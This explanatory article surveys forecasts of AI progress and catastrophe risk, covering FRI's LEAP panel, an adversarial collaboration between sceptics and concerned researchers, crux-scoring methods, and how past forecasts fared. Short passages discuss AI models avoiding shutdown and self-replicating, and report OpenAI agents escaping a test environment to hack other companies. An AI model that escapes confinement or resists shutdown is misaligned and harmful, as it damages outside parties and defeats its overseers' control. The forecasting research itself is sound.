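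In this wave the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', whereas in the XPT it had been 14 years later. The median superforecaster also expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters are therefore not always more sceptical than experts. The two studies used different definitions and different experts, so part of the gap in the XPT may have come from which experts were willing to spend months discussing human extinction.

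Panelists also forecast the length of tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a published result of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Going by published results, nearly all the progress that the experts had expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

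The same wave repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

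The rise was modest, but a change in who took part can't explain it, since the same people answered twice. FRI matched 264 experts and superforecasters across the two waves, about two thirds of the panel. Of the participants it compared, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome went from 38% to 53%, so the median expert seems to have grown more confident in an opinion already held.

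### Risk in slow and fast worlds

The next wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panelists' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, again defined as more than 10% of people dying within five years. The survey used two scenarios much like those in the 2025 question whose results FRI had misdescribed, as titotal explained. This time, panelists assumed that a scenario was true and estimated the probability of a catastrophe under it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

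| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed two thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

By these figures, a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly, but slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by the same factor. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with mask mandates in their 2021 study of reciprocal scoring. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Similarly, a world in which AI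 has made rapid progress by 2030 is probably also one in which companies were racing and governments did little to stop them, and some of the extra risk may come from those conditions. FRI says only that the comparison partially identifies the risk added by rapid progress.

The XPT's AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress, and their overall estimate is presumably between 2% and 10%. The lower figure in 2026 more likely reflects the choice of experts, again, than a decline in concern, because AI had made startling progress in the four years between the studies and LEAP's panel had just raised its estimate of AI's importance. LEAP recruited economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers to discuss AI in general, while the XPT's experts had signed up for a tournament about existential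 risk.

Studies use "catastrophe" to mean different things. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to question 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be about 85%. The experts can hardly have meant the deaths of 800 million people, so their figures needn't conflict with LEAP's 1% chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2030.

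On smaller disasters, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters and experts were nonetheless more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. In the previous wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted the following wave to benefits, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of a ten-year jump in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

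Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI decided that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

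## What happened when opposed groups worked together

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test this. They considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides might not understand each other, might expect different events by 2030, might expect different events in the longer run, or might disagree about much more than AI. The team released its full report in March 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists the article that followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

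### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers had picked them from the XPT partly for the quality of their written reasons. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy staff and people in the wider effective altruism movement had referred them.

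The sceptics prepared more than the concerned group. The organisers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on the risk from AI. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent course on the case for scepticism, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned people could be reassured. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

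| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three cited political or public reactions to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. A fourth had come to think, partly through the project's discussions, that AI might take over without killing everyone. A fifth had found evidence that early humans were less destructive to related species than the participant had thought, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The project had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks,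 so it can't show how much of the concerned group's fall came from talking to sceptics.

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. For example, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants said they were dissatisfied.

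Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement in their summary, and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side left out one of that side's main arguments, that survival would require many things to go right. Participants could also have learned to recite an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. But after eight weeks of discussion, it is hard to argue that the sceptics had simply never heard the case for concern.

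### How to measure a crux

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They think a possible crux event has a 30% chance of happening, and they would raise their estimate to 30% if it did. Their estimate if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers:

risk if the event doesn't happen = (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.157, or 15.7%

The organisers asked participants for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth. In this example, there is a 30% chance that the estimate rises by 10 percentage points and a 70% chance that it falls by about 4.3. The expected absolute change is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3, or 6 points. The expected rise and fall are 3 points each, so they cancel out. Someone with consistent probabilities can expect to change their mind, but can't expect to become more worried on average, because if they did, they should already be more worried.

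Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They call it the value of information (VOI). If r is the current risk estimate, c the chance of the crux event, r₁ the estimate if it happens and r₀ the estimate if it doesn't, then

VOI = c × K(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × K(r₀, r)

K(x, r) = x × log(x / r) + (1 − x) × log[(1 − x) / (1 − r)]

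K, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. With logarithms to base 10, the example gives a VOI of 0.0055. To make this easier to interpret, the organisers compared each crux with a crystal ball that reveals whether AI will cause the catastrophe. For someone at 20%, the crystal ball would be worth 0.217, so the crux provides about 2.5% of the information they could gain.

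A question can be informative for two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far the answer should reduce their disagreement. For two risk estimates a and b,

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

VOD = D now − [c × D if the event happens + (1 − c) × D if it doesn't]

Here c combines the two people's probabilities for the crux event, using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know whether the event happened, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

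In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60%, while Bob puts both probabilities at 1%. Bob agrees that the risk would be 60% if AGI did arrive. Their disagreement is 1.28 now, and would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.53 if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives AGI a 50% chance, so the VOD, the expected reduction in their disagreement, is about 0.52, or 40% of the current level. The arrival of AGI is a good crux for them because they disagree about whether it will happen but agree on the risk if it does.

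### What 2030 could settle

None of the project's 33 quick questions or its three longer ones about 2030 came close to that for the typical pair. The best question was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table compares it with four others.

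| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds these capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
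| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

These are group medians, and the figures in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to fit the formula that applies to one person's figures.

The report gives the names Blake and Yael to the pair with the median VOD on the METR question. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the capabilities, they would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening their gap from 22.7 to 30.3 points. If it didn't, they would move to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35%,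 which they convert to 1.2 percentage points. The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure; weighting the two possible gaps by the combined probability instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 points.

Even this small reduction depends on giving weight to Blake's opinion about what METR will find. On Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. On Blake's, it is 20.9 points. The METR question is therefore expected to narrow the gap mainly because 2030 may pass without the finding, leaving Yael less worried, and not because the two would settle on a figure in between.

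The concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others thought it would show that testing worked and would prompt governments to act. Still, the METR question, in its quick or longer version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next most successful question was the best crux for seven pairs.

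Some popular topics of debate turned out to be nearly irrelevant. The median person in both groups would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether US economic growth averages at least 4% a year or whether the US government requires tests before AI systems are released. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would point to a higher risk, eight to a lower one, and four to no change. Some saw it as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI is near.

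The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect any crux to change their minds. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. Any answer that would greatly raise a sceptic's estimate must therefore be one the sceptic thinks very unlikely.

The conditional estimates are unreliable. The organisers asked participants to estimate the risk if AI caused two disasters within three years, with a higher damage threshold for the second. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when the organisers asked again and suggested taking an hour. The group had gone from treating the disasters as a reason to raise their estimate of the risk to treating them as a reason to lower it, perhaps because participants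 had time to consider how governments would respond. Participants also predicted poorly what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments or the public had started to take AI more seriously. The list of cruxes is a useful guide to what each side finds relevant, but the 5% figure is too unreliable to support the conclusion that evidence from the next few years can't resolve the dispute.

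### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups already agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. Their answers about harm were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

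| When severe harm from AI occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30% (last row). The other rows don't quite add up to these totals because each figure is a separate median.

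Widening the definition of harm brought the two groups' forecasts closer as a ratio but not in percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap of 20 percentage points. For the wider range of harms by 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap was 27 points. Only the longer deadline brought the totals to within ten points of each other. People can also give similar totals while fearing different disasters. The median chance that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. But the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) to a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI.

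The two groups seem to differ mainly on how quickly powerful AI becomes dangerous. In the study, "powerful AI" means AI that exceeds people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Sceptics thought the remaining tasks could take a long time to automate, as they have for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Asked when AI will displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

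Sceptics also thought killing every human would be very hard. But the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. Sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the concerned group gave 32%. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% and a 25% chance of such a disaster called for the same policy response.

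### Two ways to count the steps

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement comes from beliefs that have little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves, given that the arrival of humans had driven so many large mammals to extinction.

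A concerned participant, called Teshi in the report, described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned people tend to list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose there are four independent problems, each with a 70% chance of turning out well. If catastrophe requires all four to turn out badly, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If survival requires all four to turn out well, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Two people could agree about every problem on the list and still differ almost a hundredfold about the risk. To make progress, they would have to discuss whether catastrophe requires every problem to turn out badly or only one.

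The crux ratings also suggest that the groups trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative question about 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from alignment researchers changing their minds in this way. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected people whose reasoning they trusted to have a good reason for changing their minds, and weren't planning to copy their peers.

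They also report that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred to rely on how similar situations had turned out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this isn't a general difference in worldview unless the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading. The study covered only AI, so it can't show which is true. Another reader argued that the pattern follows from the positions themselves. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, but someone who expects a break has to explain why, usually with a theory.

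### Does lasting disagreement show bias?

People who still disagree after 80 hours of discussion may all be reasoning honestly. Suppose both sides learn something that is twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. A sceptic at 0.1% should move to 0.2%, and a concerned person at 25% should move to 40%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 points to about 40. For the sceptic to reach 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. Participants mostly exchanged arguments, and few arguments are that strong.

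Long disagreements are also normal in adversarial collaborations that do collect new data. Isch and colleagues questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects in ordinary science. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured the opponent's view over their own. Isch and colleagues think motivated reasoning may be one cause, so the comparison doesn't rule out bias among the AI participants, but their failure to agree isn't special evidence of it.

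A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made a better argument for siding with the sceptics, which is that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If one doesn't persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, the commenter argued, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter also said that safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right. Superforecasters, by contrast, lose little by admitting that a risk is 2% instead of 0.1%.

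Some of this is persuasive. The concerned group's arguments don't persuade every careful listener, and anyone who finds them overwhelming should ask why. But the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they put the risk of extinction below 1% after months in the XPT, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Several concerned participants also had strong public records on short-range questions. On both sides, forecasting those questions is different from estimating the risk of extinction. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

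Sceptics often rely on base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, but no past event is very similar to the arrival of AI more capable than people. One commenter listed some of the precedents that favour the sceptics: nobody has ever built AGI, and no technology has ever been able to kill everyone. These facts come from a world without such AI, so they are good evidence that it is hard to build but little evidence of what would happen afterwards. The sceptics listed the weakness of base rates among the best arguments for concern. The extinction of other species after humans arrived is also a precedent, but a loose one, because those species did not design humans as people design AI.

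The difficulty with base rates doesn't make 20% right. When precedents are poor, forecasters have to rely more on theory, and theories about unprecedented events also have a poor record. The sceptics' refusal to change their estimates gives a concerned person reason to lower their own somewhat, but not to adopt 0.12%, because superforecasters have no record of accuracy on questions like this one.

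### A crux that came early

At least one of the cruxes appears to have been resolved already. The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support the proof-checking software Lean endorsed it the next day.

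A panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy would decide the question, and they would have to agree that key parts of the solution came from prompts to an AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute that awards the Millennium prizes won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof. That shouldn't affect the crux, which requires a solution and doesn't mention the prize.

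The sceptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics were less surprised by what AI could do. But neither group had expected the answer to matter much. The median concerned participant valued it at 0.3% of what the crystal ball would reveal, and the median sceptic valued it at nothing.

Another crux, one of the sceptics' five most informative, was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies. This comes close to meeting the crux, but OpenAI's pause in training may not count as an attempt to disable the agents.

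The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and its wording may cause problems before then. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what it means for a model to avoid being switched off. It could mean running several copies of itself, so that the others can replace any that are shut down. It could also mean breaking into secure private computing clusters and operating from there, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

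## How earlier estimates have fared

Nobody can score forecasts about 2050 or 2100 yet, but the same tournaments, surveys and panels also included questions about test scores, mathematical proofs and other events of the next few years. Some of those forecasts can now be scored. AI builders make public predictions too, though few are precise enough to check.

### The XPT's first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 XPT had resolved. Three were about the language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group assigned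 to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the IMO | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as one yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but both groups thought each of these results less likely than not.

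Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. The experts lost their lead partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

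In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts may have understood AI better, but specialists who are generally optimistic about their own technology would have produced the same pattern.

FRI also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either algorithm. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. Participants did far better than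 educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. For short-range questions with good past data, the trend is probably a better starting point than an expert's forecast.

### A Millennium problem 24 years early

The surveys' early forecasts fared better than the XPT's forecasts on AI. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the first ESPAI's median forecasts for specific tasks with what AI could do by March 2023. By Levermore's count, respondents had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying their predicted times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

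The respondents had the general pace about right, although their score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore also warns that some judgments about whether AI had reached a milestone were subjective.

Other forecasters of that period may have tended to expect faster AI progress than occurred. Coefficient Giving (2023), the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The analysis found weak, inconclusive evidence of this tendency.

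The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer, including wiring a new house (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) and routinely proving new theorems fit for top journals (22 years). They expected the hardest task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27 years, until 2050.

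AI did this in less than three years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. They showed that the equations describing how fluids move can "blow up", with part of the fluid flowing infinitely fast. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean for checking. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed on 20 November.

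Whether these proofs meet the survey's milestone depends on how much human help it allows. In the full question, which Grace and colleagues print in an appendix, an AI receives a list of unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". The Riemann proof does not qualify, because Levent Alpöge guided the search. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), he said he had found the proof "working with Claude".

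The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer. People at OpenAI chose the problem and set the agents to work, but the question allows this, since somebody has to supply the list. The agents relied heavily on a method developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as a human solver might have done. A dispute is more troublesome. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have had access to unpublished work the two had done using OpenAI's models. If they did, the agents may have had the kind of help the question rules out.

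The survey also asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A lab that succeeded in September 2026 could presumably have started a year earlier, so the task may have become feasible in 2025.

Other forecasts used different wordings. In late 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. Bazir's summary of the panel's forecasts gives 20% for 2030. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. A broader Metaculus question by the user isinlor, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (2020),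 stood at 38% in November 2025.

| Forecast | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Riemann, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023: 50% by 2050, no further human input | Probably counts | Does not count |
| LEAP 2025: 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, AI solves or substantially assists | Counts | Counts |
| Metaculus 2024: median 2035, AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof | Counts once a journal publishes it | Does not count |
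| Metaculus 2020: 38% that AI solves the next one | Probably counts | Not the next one |

A milestone with a 50% chance of being reached by 2050 could still be reached much earlier. If the chance were the same every year, a median wait of 27 years would imply about a 7% chance of success within three years. The survey's respondents were surprised, but one surprise can't show that their dates are generally too late.

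Judging long-range forecasts early also tends to make them look too cautious. An event forecast for 2040 or 2050 can happen in 2026, but nobody can say it is late until the forecast date has passed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives 50% dates of 2050 for 20 milestones. In 2026 the few that have resolved will all have come early, so the panel will appear too cautious. LEAP's forecast that AI would reach 33% on a set of hard programming problems by 2030 has the same weakness, because an early result could only show that it was too low. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such as those on the three language-model tests in the XPT, can be judged more fairly.

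Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters on LEAP gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.81. AI may not be the whole reason they were wrong. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI and had shared the work with others months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

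ESPAI's respondents were wrong about the order of events as well as the date. They expected AI to solve the Millennium problem three years after HLMI, but AI solved it while people still did many tasks better than machines. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, solving a Millennium problem takes much less general ability than respondents assumed, and it would be a mistake to make the HLMI forecast 24 years earlier because the mathematics came 24 years early.

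### Forecasts for the year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed the answers of 421 participants, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. They were much more worried than ESPAI's respondents and expected faster progress.

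| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
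| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by a group that worked on the survey, describes the combined forecast as about right on benchmarks. That is fair overall, since two of the five forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were too low. All five were closer than an assumption of no change, although the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only slightly closer. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Epoch AI read participants' explanations and found that many had not extended the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

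Extending a trend doesn't help much if the trend changes or the starting figure is out of date. The survey's revenue figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, so even with the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, which was more than even people who expected machines to surpass humans within a few years had predicted.

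Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. These questions partly tested whether people could predict a company's decisions about its own ratings, which is a different skill from predicting what its models can do.

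LEAP's participants forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May had already passed the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. The final errors won't be known until the question closes on 31 December, but with more than seven months left after that result, the experts' median was probably too low.

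### What builders predicted in public

Builders' forecasts are harder to score because they rarely come with probabilities. A simple rule is to count a forecast as a hit if the event happened within a year of the date the speaker gave. The same rule applies to forecasts by people outside the companies.

| Speaker | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | A solution to Navier–Stokes in 12 to 18 months | Hit: two to eight months too early |
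| Terence Tao, mathematician, shortly before the proof | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | Miss: about 24 years too late |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably during President Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |

*Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027*, a prediction-market question, paraphrases Hassabis's forecast from an interview with the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and takes it to mean that Google DeepMind would have the solution. OpenAI found it instead. The forecast would therefore count as a miss if the company had to be right, and also if 18 months were a strict deadline. Even so, it was far closer than the survey's 2050.

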